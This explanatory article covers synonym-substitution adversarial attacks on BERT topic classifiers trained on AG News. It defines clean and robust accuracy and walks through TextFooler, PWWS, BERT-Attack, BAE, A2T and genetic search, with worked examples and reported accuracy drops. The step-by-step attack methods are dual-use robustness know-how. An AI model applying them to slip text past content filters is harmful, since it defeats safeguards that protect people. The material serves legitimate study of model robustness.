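# BERT news classifiers under synonym substitution: AG News, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

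## The news classifier, its accuracy, and what a synonym swap tests

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. AG News is a collection of short news items that researchers use to test programs that sort text by topic. A BERT model trained on AG News assigns the right topic to about 94% or 95% of unseen items. Since 2019, several research groups have built programs that attack such classifiers by replacing some of an item's words with supposed synonyms and searching for a version that the model gets wrong. The resulting drop in accuracy ranges from small to very large, depending on the attack and its rules.

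### The dataset

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built AG News from a web corpus of 496,835 categorised articles from more than 2,000 news sources. They kept only the title and short description of each article in the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology). *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the paper, lists the original category sizes, which range from 41,194 articles in Science/Technology to 81,456 in World. Zhang et al. randomly drew 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items from each category, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600.

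*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, reports that AG News items average 43 words, with title and description joined into one text. A sample in *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) has the title "Giddy Phelps Touches Gold for First Time" and a description that gives the swimmer's event and his world-record time. A person could file it under Sports from almost any two of its content words.

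The four classes are equally large, so random guessing scores 25%. The training and test items are drawn at random from the same pool, so the test items are worded much like those the model trained on.

### How BERT arrives at a topic

BERT-base, the version that Jin and colleagues and most later attackers target, is a stack of 12 Transformer layers with 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) first trained it on unlabelled text, about 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on labelled items, then adds an output for news topics.

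The fine-tuned model's tokeniser first splits a news item into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while rarer words break into several pieces, with a double hash sign marking each piece that continues a word. BERT can therefore take in almost any English word, and a rare synonym enters as a different sequence of pieces. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the longest AG News item has 221 pieces, well below BERT's limit of 512, so the model always receives the whole text.

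The tokeniser also puts a special classification marker in front of the text. Each token, the marker included, becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and each of the 12 layers recomputes every vector in the light of all the others. After the last layer, the vector at the marker's position serves as a summary of the whole item. Call it $h$. A linear layer, which is a table $W$ of 4 rows and 768 columns, turns $h$ into four scores, one per topic, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

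$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}, \qquad z = Wh$$

Suppose the scores for a news item are 4 for Business, 1 for Science/Technology, 0.5 for World and 0 for Sports. Softmax gives Business 91%, Science/Technology 4.5%, World 2.7% and Sports 1.7%, so the model predicts Business.

Training usually measures how wrong such an output is with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, $-\log p(y \mid h)$. The loss is about 0.09 if the item's label is Business and about 3.1 if it is Science/Technology. After each small batch of items, the training program adjusts the 3,072 new weights in $W$ and all of BERT's pretrained parameters to lower the loss. Sun and colleagues used batches of 24 items, at most four passes over the data, and a step size of 0.00002. In their test on film reviews, training failed to converge with steps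 twenty times larger.

Fine-tuning all of BERT improved accuracy on AG News only slightly. Sun and colleagues reached 94.75% with full fine-tuning, against 94.08% when they used BERT only to supply input features to a separate network.

### Clean accuracy

These percentages are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test items that the classifier labels correctly. Write $f(x)$ for the topic that the model assigns to text $x$, $y_i$ for the label of the $i$-th item and $n$ for the number of test items. Let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Then

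$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i\}$$

Different groups report nearly the same clean accuracy for BERT-base. Jin and colleagues report 94.6% on the full test set, and Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) report 94.57% in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, tested on 3,800 items and got a mean of 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, so the choice of seed has little effect. The choice of test items has a larger one. Because attacks are slow, researchers usually run them on a sample of 1,000 items, where the 95% margin of error for accuracy at this level is roughly 1.4 points either way. The 94.2% that Jin and colleagues report for their own sample of 1,000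 is therefore not meaningfully different from their 94.6%.

An accuracy of 94.6% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, but only about two points above the 92.36% reached by the best classifier that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun tried in 2015. That was a linear classifier, not a neural network. It used counts of words and phrases of up to five words, with more weight on the rarer ones. A program with no representation of meaning can therefore achieve most of the improvement over guessing.

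Much larger models have not outperformed fine-tuned BERT either. Valdes Gonzalez tested two general-purpose chat models with instructions but no examples; Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.36% and GPT-4o 88.00%. Neither is a frontier model any longer, so the gap may have narrowed. But *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (September 2026) found much the same with a newer open model of 27 billion parameters. That model scored 89.0% without examples, which was not statistically different from the 89.1% of a naive Bayes classifier, a decades-old method based on word counts. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored higher than both after fine-tuning, at 90.6%. It reached 94.11% in Valdes Gonzalez's experiments, so comparisons within each paper are more useful than comparisons of absolute scores between them.

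The top scores come from systems that combine a large language model with the labelled training set. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, reached 96.40% by prompting a model to list clues, reason from them and then decide. The prompt included similar training items picked out by a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT). The highest published score appears to be the 97.61% of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing The Limit of LLM Capacity for Text Classification*. Their system, RGPT, chains seven fine-tuned copies of LLaMA 2 and trains each with extra weight on the examples the previous copy got wrong. This self-reported figure deserves some caution, because their single fine-tuned LLaMA 2 scored only 90.53%, four points below an ordinary BERT, which suggests that the basic set-up was far from optimal.

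Perfect accuracy is probably impossible because some of the labels are doubtful. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) sorted the 475 test errors of one fine-tuned BERT-base into groups of related mistakes. In one group of 139 items about companies and their technology, the label was nearly always Science/Technology and the prediction nearly always Business. The authors suspected that the labels were wrong. In another group of 45, the model classified every Business item as World, perhaps because the texts named countries. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) also found the most confusion between Business and Science/Technology. One of its examples, "Google IPO faces Playboy slip-up", is labelled Business, but a reasonable editor could have chosen another category. For items like these, a "correct" prediction is little more than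 one that matches the category the news feed used.

### Adversarial examples and black-box access

Clean accuracy measures performance only on the wording that journalists used. Suppose a model classifies an item beginning "Oil prices soar" as Business, but changes its prediction to World when "petroleum" replaces "oil". Most people would call this a defect, but the clean accuracy score would not reflect it.

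The altered text in this made-up case is an adversarial example. In Jin and colleagues' definition, an altered text $X_{adv}$ counts as one if it meets two conditions:

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

An attack succeeds if the model $F$ changes its prediction and a similarity score between the altered and original texts stays at or above a threshold $\epsilon$ that the attacker sets. Hauser and colleagues also require the model to have labelled the original correctly, so that its existing mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

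Jin and colleagues set stricter requirements in their written description than in their formula. The description says that people should still give the altered text the same label, judge that it means the same, and find it natural and grammatical. The formula replaces these judgments with one number that a program computes. A text can satisfy the formula and still strike a reader as nonsense, and the two papers disagree sharply about how often this happens in practice.

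The definition doesn't specify what access the attacker has to the model, but most synonym attacks on BERT assume black-box access. The attacker doesn't know the architecture, parameters or training data of the target model, the classifier under attack. He can only query it, which means sending it a text and getting back the predicted label and the confidence scores, here the four softmax probabilities. With white-box access, he would also have the model's internals and could use its gradients to compute which words matter most.

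Confidence scores greatly help an attacker who has only black-box access. If a swap lowers the score for Business from 91% to 70%, the label doesn't change, but the attacker learns that the swap helped and can add another. A service that returned only labels would not give him this guidance.

### The average case and the worst case

An attack's rules determine which altered texts it may use for a given item. Call this set of allowed substitutions $S(x)$, and let it include the unaltered text $x$. Robust accuracy is then the share of test items that the model labels correctly under every allowed substitution:

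$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y_i\}$$

Robust accuracy, like clean accuracy, is an average over items, but each item now contributes the minimum over the texts in $S(x_i)$. This minimum is 1 if the model classifies every text in the set correctly and 0 otherwise. Since the set includes the original text, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

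One could also draw altered texts from $S(x_i)$ at random and record how often the model classifies them correctly, which gives an average over wordings as well as items. A small invented test set shows how much the three numbers can differ. It has five items, each with ten allowed texts, including the original.

| Item | Label | Original text | Allowed texts labelled correctly | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
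| A | Sports | right | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| B | World | right | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| C | Business | right | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| D | Science/Technology | right | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| E | Business | wrong | 1 of 10 | 0 |

The model labels four of the five originals correctly, so clean accuracy is 80%. It labels 37 of the 50 allowed texts correctly, so its accuracy on a random draw is 74%. Only item A is labeled correctly under every substitution, so robust accuracy is 20%. Items B and C are each mislabeled in one wording out of ten. Item E shows that a swap can also correct a mistake, which raises the random-draw average but not robust accuracy.

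Real sets are much larger. If 20 of an item's 43 words each have five permitted replacements, the number of allowed texts is 6 to the power of 20, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Random testing can easily miss rare failures in a set of that size. If one allowed text in a thousand fools the model, a hundred random draws will miss the problem about nine times in ten, whereas an attacker who follows the confidence scores may find it quickly. The set is also too large to run the model on every text. An attack therefore measures only accuracy under attack, the share of items still labelled correctly after that particular search, and robust accuracy may be lower.

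Random swaps test how well the classifier handles typical rewording, but only to the extent that they resemble the changes writers really make. This might matter to a newsroom whose feeds vary in style but aren't written to deceive the classifier. Chosen swaps test whether someone who wants to fool the classifier, such as a person trying to get text past a filter, could find a rewording that does so.

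Random synonym replacement was first used on AG News to help train classifiers. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun enlarged their training sets by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms from a thesaurus, assuming that this would not change a text's topic. They favoured few replacements per text and synonyms close to a word's most common meaning. The added data lowered the clean test error of one of their smaller networks from 10.87% to 9.12%, but raised that of the larger version from 8.55% to 8.93%.

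Hauser and colleagues come close to comparing random synonym swaps with swaps chosen by an attack on the same BERT. For each test item, they made eight copies, replaced 40% of the words (excluding stop words such as "the") with random neighbours from a table of word vectors built to place synonyms together, and classified the item by the model's summed scores over the eight copies. Accuracy was 87.89%, compared with 94.57% on clean text. TextFooler, choosing its swaps under the same limit on word similarity, changed the prediction on 84.99% of the items it attacked. In Jin and colleagues' own experiment, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. The random and TextFooler tests are not exactly equivalent, because accuracy on a single random copy would probably be lower than on eight combined, and TextFooler also has to meet a sentence-similarity requirement that doesn't apply to the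 random swaps. Neither difference looks large enough to account for the gap.

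## How an attack finds the words that change the prediction

TextFooler changes far more predictions than random swapping because it uses the target model's confidence scores to choose which words to replace and their replacements. It first ranks an item's words by how strongly each one supports the correct topic. It then replaces them one at a time in that order until the predicted topic changes or no words are left.

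### Ranking words by deletion

An attacker with black-box access can't see what the model does with a word, but he can take the word out and query the model again. TextFooler does this for every word in the item. Let $X$ be the item, $Y$ its correct label, $F_Y(X)$ the probability that the model gives to that label, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ the item without the word $w_i$. Jin and colleagues define the importance score of $w_i$ as

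$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if } F(X) = F(X_{\setminus w_i}) = Y \\[4pt] \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big) & \text{if } F(X) = Y,\; F(X_{\setminus w_i}) = \bar Y \neq Y \end{cases}$$

The upper line applies when deleting a word leaves the predicted topic unchanged, and the score is the drop in confidence in the correct label. The lower line applies when the deletion changes the prediction to another topic $\bar Y$. It adds the model's gain in confidence in the new topic, which moves such words towards the top of the list. A score can be negative if deleting the word raises the model's confidence in the correct topic.

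Once it has the ranking, TextFooler strikes out stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would tend to break the grammar.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, measured how much this kind of ranking helps. Their attack hides each word behind a mask token instead of deleting it, but otherwise ranks words similarly. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it cut a BERT model's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, to 20.2% in random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. It replaced 8.8% of the words when it started with the most important, against 15.0% in the reverse order. The ranking helps, but even the reverse order removed most of the model's accuracy, which suggests that the replacements matter more than the order in which the attack tries them.

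### Finding a replacement

TextFooler finds replacements using word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which is a poor guide to whether they are synonyms. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that "fast" and "slow" end up as neighbours, as do "English" and "Australian". TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are ordinary vectors adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Each word still has only one vector for all its senses, so its nearest neighbours may be synonyms for the wrong sense.

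For the top-ranked word, the program takes up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Jin and colleagues chose these two values by experiment. More neighbours or a lower cut-off would give the attack more candidates, but the replacements would be further from the original meaning.

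Two filters then shorten the list. The part-of-speech filter discards any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word, so a noun can only replace a noun. The sentence-similarity filter puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to compare the whole text before and after the substitution. USE turns each version into a vector, and the program discards the candidate if the cosine similarity between the two vectors is below a threshold.

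TextFooler queries the target model with the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the predicted topic, the attack succeeds and TextFooler returns the successful version most similar to the original text. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word in the ranking. If no candidate lowers the confidence, it leaves the word unchanged. The attack fails if TextFooler reaches the end of the ranking without changing the prediction.

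### Two rounds on one headline

The headline and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model classifies "Software maker lifts profit forecast after strong sales" as Business, with a probability of 0.88. TextFooler queries the model once with the whole headline and eight more times, each time with a different word removed.

| Deleted word | World | Sports | Business | Science/Technology | Importance score |
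|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.10 | |
| software | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| maker | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| lifts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| profit | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| forecast | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| after | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| strong | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| sales | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

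Deleting "profit" changes the prediction to Science/Technology, so the lower line of the formula applies: (0.88 − 0.41) + (0.54 − 0.10) = 0.91. Deleting "sales" leaves the prediction at Business and lowers its probability by only 0.26. "Software" has a negative score because it is the only word that points to technology. The attack filters out the stop word "after", and the ranking begins with "profit", "sales" and "forecast".

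Suppose five words are close enough to "profit": "earnings", "gain", "benefit", "advantage" and "profitable". The part-of-speech filter discards "profitable" because it is an adjective, and the sentence-similarity filter discards "advantage". TextFooler queries the model with the remaining three, then tries three replacements for "sales" in the next round.

| Round | Replacement | World | Sports | Business | Science/Technology |
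|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | profit → earnings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 1 | profit → gain | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 1 | profit → benefit | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2 | sales → sale | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | sales → marketing | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 | sales → vending | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

No replacement for "profit" changes the prediction, so TextFooler keeps "benefit", the candidate that gives Business the lowest probability. "Earnings" would read more naturally, but it raises the probability of Business and so doesn't help the attack.

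Round 2 starts from the altered headline, "Software maker lifts benefit forecast after strong sales". Replacing "sales" with either "marketing" or "vending" changes the prediction from Business to Science/Technology. "Vending" lowers the Business score more, but when several substitutes change the prediction, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original headline. If the similarity is 0.86 with "marketing" and 0.81 with "vending", it returns "Software maker lifts benefit forecast after strong marketing". It has replaced two of the eight words, a modification rate of 25%.

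TextFooler therefore prefers the most similar text only in the last round. In every earlier round, it considers the candidates that meet a minimum similarity and picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

### Counting the queries

The attack on this headline takes 15 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and three for the candidates in each round. For an item of $n$ words, the total is

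$$1 + n + \sum_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the number of candidates that the program tries for the $j$-th word it reaches. Jin and colleagues report an average of 357 queries per AG News item against BERT. With 43 words per item, about 44 of those go on the ranking and the other 310 or so on candidates.

TextFooler needs far fewer queries than an exhaustive search because it settles each word before going on to the next. A 43-word item with 20 replaceable words and 50 candidates for each has about $10^{34}$ altered versions, but TextFooler would query at most 1,044 texts.

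This shortcut makes the search less thorough. TextFooler ranks the words only once, on the unaltered text, and never undoes a swap. If two swaps would change the prediction together but neither lowers the model's confidence on its own, TextFooler rejects each in turn and never tries the pair.

### Which text the similarity check uses

Jin and colleagues describe the sentence-similarity filter inconsistently. In line 14 of their published pseudocode, the filter compares the text containing the new candidate with $X_{adv}$, the text as altered so far, but in their prose it compares that text with the source text $X$.

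Line 14 compares each candidate with the current text, which in round 1 is the original. In round 2 of the example, the headline with "marketing" only has to be close to the one that already contains "benefit". A series of small steps can therefore take a text further from the original than the threshold would allow in a single step, which makes the attack easier. On AG News, TextFooler replaced an average of 22% of the words, or nine to ten out of 43, so a text can drift over many steps. Line 22 uses the original text to choose among successful candidates, but only after they have passed the weaker check in line 14.

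The pseudocode and the prose have a smaller mismatch over when the program queries the model. In the pseudocode, the program queries it only for candidates that pass the sentence-similarity filter, whereas in the prose it computes the model's scores for every candidate that passes the part-of-speech filter. If the program follows the prose, the example takes 16 queries, because "advantage" counts too.

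Anyone reimplementing TextFooler has to settle such details. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks. The library's version of TextFooler follows line 14. Its sentence check compares stretches of 15 words and skips shorter texts, so it would not have checked the example headline. Its cut-off for word similarity is 0.5, compared with 0.7 in the original paper.

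### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues build every attack in their library from four parts:

- The goal function determines whether an altered text counts as a success and scores how close it has come. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label.
- The transformation is the source of candidates. For TextFooler, this is the table of counter-fitted embeddings.
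- The constraints rule out candidates or whole texts, as the part-of-speech and sentence-similarity filters do.
- The search method decides which altered texts to try, and in what order.

A tutorial in the TextAttack documentation shows how independent the parts of an attack are. It attacks a BERT model for AG News with a transformation that replaces any word with "banana" and no constraint on meaning, while the rest of the attack runs as usual. The model's prediction for an item headed "Card fraud unit nets 36,000 cards" changes from Science/Technology to World after a single swap, which turns "card fraud unit" into "banana fraud unit" later in the item. The attack changed the prediction on eight items out of ten.

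The tutorial also shows how many queries an attack can need without ranking the words first. Its search method scores a swap at every position before each replacement. Even with only one candidate per word, it used 934 queries per item on average, though the ten items were longer than usual, at 63 words.

The transformation and the constraints together determine which substitutions are allowed, and the search method determines how well the attack explores them. One attack can therefore look stronger than another because it searches better or because its rules permit more substitutions. Comparing whole attacks usually doesn't separate these two causes. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) separates them by giving its own search method the same synonym sets as the competing attack.

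This division is less clear at line 14, however. If the similarity check depends on the text as altered so far, the set of allowed substitutions depends partly on the search, because the same final text can be allowed when reached by one sequence of swaps and rejected when reached by another.

The attacks that researchers most often compare with TextFooler on BERT are all untargeted in their usual form but differ in the other three parts.

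| Attack | Search method | Source of candidates | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Ranks words by deletion | Counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, USE similarity |
| PWWS | Ranks words by importance times the effect of the best synonym | WordNet | None on the sentence |
| BERT-Attack | Ranks words by masking | BERT, with the word visible | Limit on words replaced, loose USE similarity |
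| BAE | Ranks words by deletion | BERT, with the word hidden | Part of speech, USE similarity |
| A2T | Ranks words by gradient | Counter-fitted embeddings | Part of speech, DistilBERT similarity |
| Genetic attack (2018) | Evolves a population of texts | Counter-fitted embeddings | Limit on words replaced, word distance, language model |
| GAversary | Evolves a population of texts | Embeddings that fit the surrounding words | None on the sentence |

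### PWWS: synonyms from a dictionary

Ren and colleagues introduced PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency) in 2019, shortly before TextFooler. It takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. People compiled those sets, so each candidate is a synonym in at least one sense of the word. But *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* notes that PWWS ignores the word's context when it collects candidates.

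PWWS chooses the best replacement for every word before it changes any of them. According to *Semantic Stealth* (2024), it tries each WordNet synonym of a word and keeps the one that shifts the model's probability the most. It also computes the word's saliency, which *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines as the drop in the correct label's probability when a word outside the model's vocabulary replaces the original. PWWS then orders the words by the product of this shift and the saliency, as *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes, and replaces them in that order.

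The product can rank words differently from TextFooler. Suppose hiding "profit" lowers the probability of the Business label by 0.47, but its most harmful synonym lowers it by only 0.05, while the figures for "sales" are 0.26 and 0.20. TextFooler would start with "profit", but PWWS would start with "sales" because 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.052 is more than 0.47 × 0.05 = 0.024. PWWS therefore leaves important words with harmless synonyms until after it has tried better swaps. However, it must first query the model with every synonym of every word, even if one swap would have been enough.

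PWWS also has a special rule for names, which matters for news. According to Roth and colleagues, it replaces a named entity with the most frequent entity of the same type from another class. For example, it could replace a company in a Business item with the company that appears most often in Science/Technology items. The new name is hardly a synonym, and choosing it requires some knowledge of the training data. The version of PWWS in TextAttack lists only the WordNet swaps.

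An attack's method for finding words and its source of synonyms are easy to recombine with those of other attacks. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) keeps WordNet as the source of synonyms but uses LIME, a general tool for estimating which parts of an input a prediction depends on, to find the words to replace.

### BERT-Attack and BAE: candidates from a language model

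Embeddings and dictionaries give the same candidates for a word wherever it appears. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, instead look for words that fit the particular sentence. They use a second copy of BERT, not fine-tuned to classify topics, which predicts words from context much as it did in its original training.

BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place when it generates candidates to replace it. If "cat" were hidden in Li and colleagues' example, "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. With the word visible, BERT's most probable predictions at that position tend to stay closer to it. This also saves time, because a single run of BERT over the unaltered text produces candidates for every position.

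BERT splits rare words into pieces and predicts candidates for each piece separately. BERT-Attack therefore forms every combination of these candidates and uses BERT to score how natural each one is. TextAttack's version uses 48 candidates per piece, which gives 110,592 combinations for a three-piece word.

BERT-Attack has few filters. It discards stop words, but it discards antonyms only in sentiment tasks, where swapping "good" for "bad" would change the correct label, so antonyms can get through on AG News. Li and colleagues also set a threshold for Universal Sentence Encoder similarity, but the TextAttack version accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.2 and allows the attack to replace up to 40% of the words.

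*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does. It then replaces each word in turn with a mask token and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers as candidates. Some fillers may reverse the meaning. In the paper's own example, BERT may well propose "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". To prevent this, BAE uses a part-of-speech check and requires a USE similarity of at least 0.8. It then chooses as TextFooler does. If any candidates change the prediction, it picks the most similar of them, and otherwise it picks the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Because BAE masks words in the text as altered so far, its candidates for a word can depend on earlier swaps.

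BAE can also insert words next to existing ones. Garg and Ramakrishnan define four modes: replacing only, inserting only, doing either at each position, and doing both. Only the first is limited to substitution, so it is the best match for the other attacks here.

### A2T: ranking by gradient

Deletion ranking needs one query for every word, which adds up on long texts. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, wanted an attack fast enough to produce training examples in bulk, so A2T (short for Attacking to Training) uses the model's gradients instead. It measures the importance of a word as

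$$I(w_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(x, y) \rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the word's input vector, and $L$ is the training loss. The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes with each number in that vector, and the formula adds up the absolute values of these slopes. If a word is split into several pieces, A2T averages over them. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the scores for all the words.

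The shortcut requires white-box access, which an outside attacker wouldn't normally have. It is also an approximation. Roth and colleagues explain that an attacker can't tell from the size of the gradient which way a given replacement will move the prediction. This seems to matter little in practice, because in an earlier comparison they cite, the ways of ranking words performed similarly and the gradient was the most efficient.

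A2T finds candidate replacement words using the same kind of counter-fitted embeddings as TextFooler, and computes the neighbours in advance. It replaces USE with a version of DistilBERT trained to measure sentence similarity, which needs a tenth as much memory.

Yoo and Qi timed attacks on a BERT model using 1,000 IMDB film reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, or nearly five hours. Ranking words by gradients instead of deletion, with no other change, cut this to 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T attack took 5,988 seconds. The gain on AG News is probably smaller, because film reviews average 215 words and news items only 43.

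### Genetic search and GAversary

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and improves them over many generations, so it can find combinations of swaps that TextFooler, which commits to one swap at a time, would miss. Alzantot and colleagues published the first well-known attack of this kind in 2018. In Roth and colleagues' account, it makes a set of differently altered copies of the item and scores each by how close it brings the model to a mistake. It then picks pairs of copies, favouring those with higher scores, and creates a new text from each pair by taking each word at random from one of the two. It makes further random swaps in the new texts and repeats the cycle.

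One copy of the earlier example headline might replace "profit" with "benefit", while another might replace "sales" with "marketing" and "strong" with "robust". Their offspring could inherit "benefit" and "marketing" but not "robust", the combination that fools the model.

The 2018 genetic attack takes candidate words from counter-fitted embeddings, then uses a language model to discard those that don't fit the context. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), this step removes an average of 65% of the candidates. The search is still slow. Li and colleagues counted 3,495 queries per AG News item for the genetic attack, compared with 357 for TextFooler and 213 for BERT-Attack. On IMDB reviews, the genetic attack took 2,582 seconds per item, compared with about 42 for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack.

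In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (June 2026), Singh, Brownlee and Elawady present GAversary, an attempt to make genetic search more efficient. It stores each altered text as a list of changes, each consisting of a position and a replacement word. The initial texts have up to five changes each. To add another, the program picks a word at random and estimates an embedding that would fit in its place, using up to four words on either side but not the word itself. It then finds the closest words in a table of counter-fitted embeddings and uses the one that pushes the model's prediction furthest towards an error, given the changes already in the list.

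GAversary has no part-of-speech filter and doesn't check sentence similarity. It is supposed to leave stop words alone, but Singh and colleagues report that it replaced "the" with "per" in several texts.

Singh and colleagues ran three attacks on an AG News item with the headline "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours". GAversary replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and, later in the text, "final frontier" with "ultimate frontier". A2T made four changes, including "Visits" for "Tours" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday", which alters a fact. BAE needed only one change, replacing "Passes" with "senate", so the headline began "Congress senate Bill". The part-of-speech filter in TextAttack's version of BAE lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which probably explains this substitution.

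On AG News, GAversary used an average of 218 queries per item against BERT. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 60 in their text but 20 in their table of settings, and the smaller number fits the low query count better. BAE averaged 123 queries and A2T only 27. Both work under strict constraints in these versions, so they often have few candidates to try, and they stop early without having changed the prediction if they run out. Their lower counts therefore don't show that they search better. Query counts also exclude the attacker's own computing, such as running BERT to propose words or a sentence encoder to check them.

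## How far accuracy falls under attack

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 AG News items, and accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%. They also tested two older kinds of network, and both did worse. WordCNN is a convolutional network that detects informative sequences of three to five words. WordLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions.

| Target model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words replaced | Sentence similarity | Queries per item |
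|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| WordLSTM | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 0.63 | 273 |
| WordCNN | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 0.76 | 228 |

Under attack, a classifier that guessed at random on every query would score almost zero, because the attack can query it hundreds of times per item and needs only one wrong answer to succeed. BERT's 12.5% is higher than that, although it is half of the 25% that random guessing scores on four equally large classes without an attack.

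BERT was harder to fool than the older networks. Under attack, it still classified 125 of the 1,000 items correctly, compared with 38 for WordLSTM and 15 for WordCNN, and the attack had to replace more words and send more queries. But the three models' clean accuracies were within three points of each other, and all three fell below 13% under attack, so BERT's pretraining gave it only a little protection against this attack.

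### AG News and four other datasets

Jin and colleagues also attacked BERT on four two-class tasks. In three of them, the model decides whether a reviewer is positive or negative. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains customer reviews. In the fourth task, the model decides whether a news article is real or fake.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words replaced | Sentence similarity |
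|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |

AG News is in the middle of the five datasets for accuracy under attack, but TextFooler had to change the largest share of its text. It therefore has the highest modification rate, and it also has the lowest sentence similarity. The two measures are related. Similarity rises with each step down the table as the modification rate falls, and Jin and colleagues found that a straight line relating the two fits their classification results very closely (an r-squared of 0.94).

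Length partly explains why attacks had to change a larger share of the words in AG News items than in reviews, since a few well-chosen swaps are a small share of a long review. But MR sentences are half as long as AG News items and still needed a smaller share of their words changed, so length isn't the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that a news item contains many words that indicate its topic, while a review's verdict may depend on one or two adjectives.

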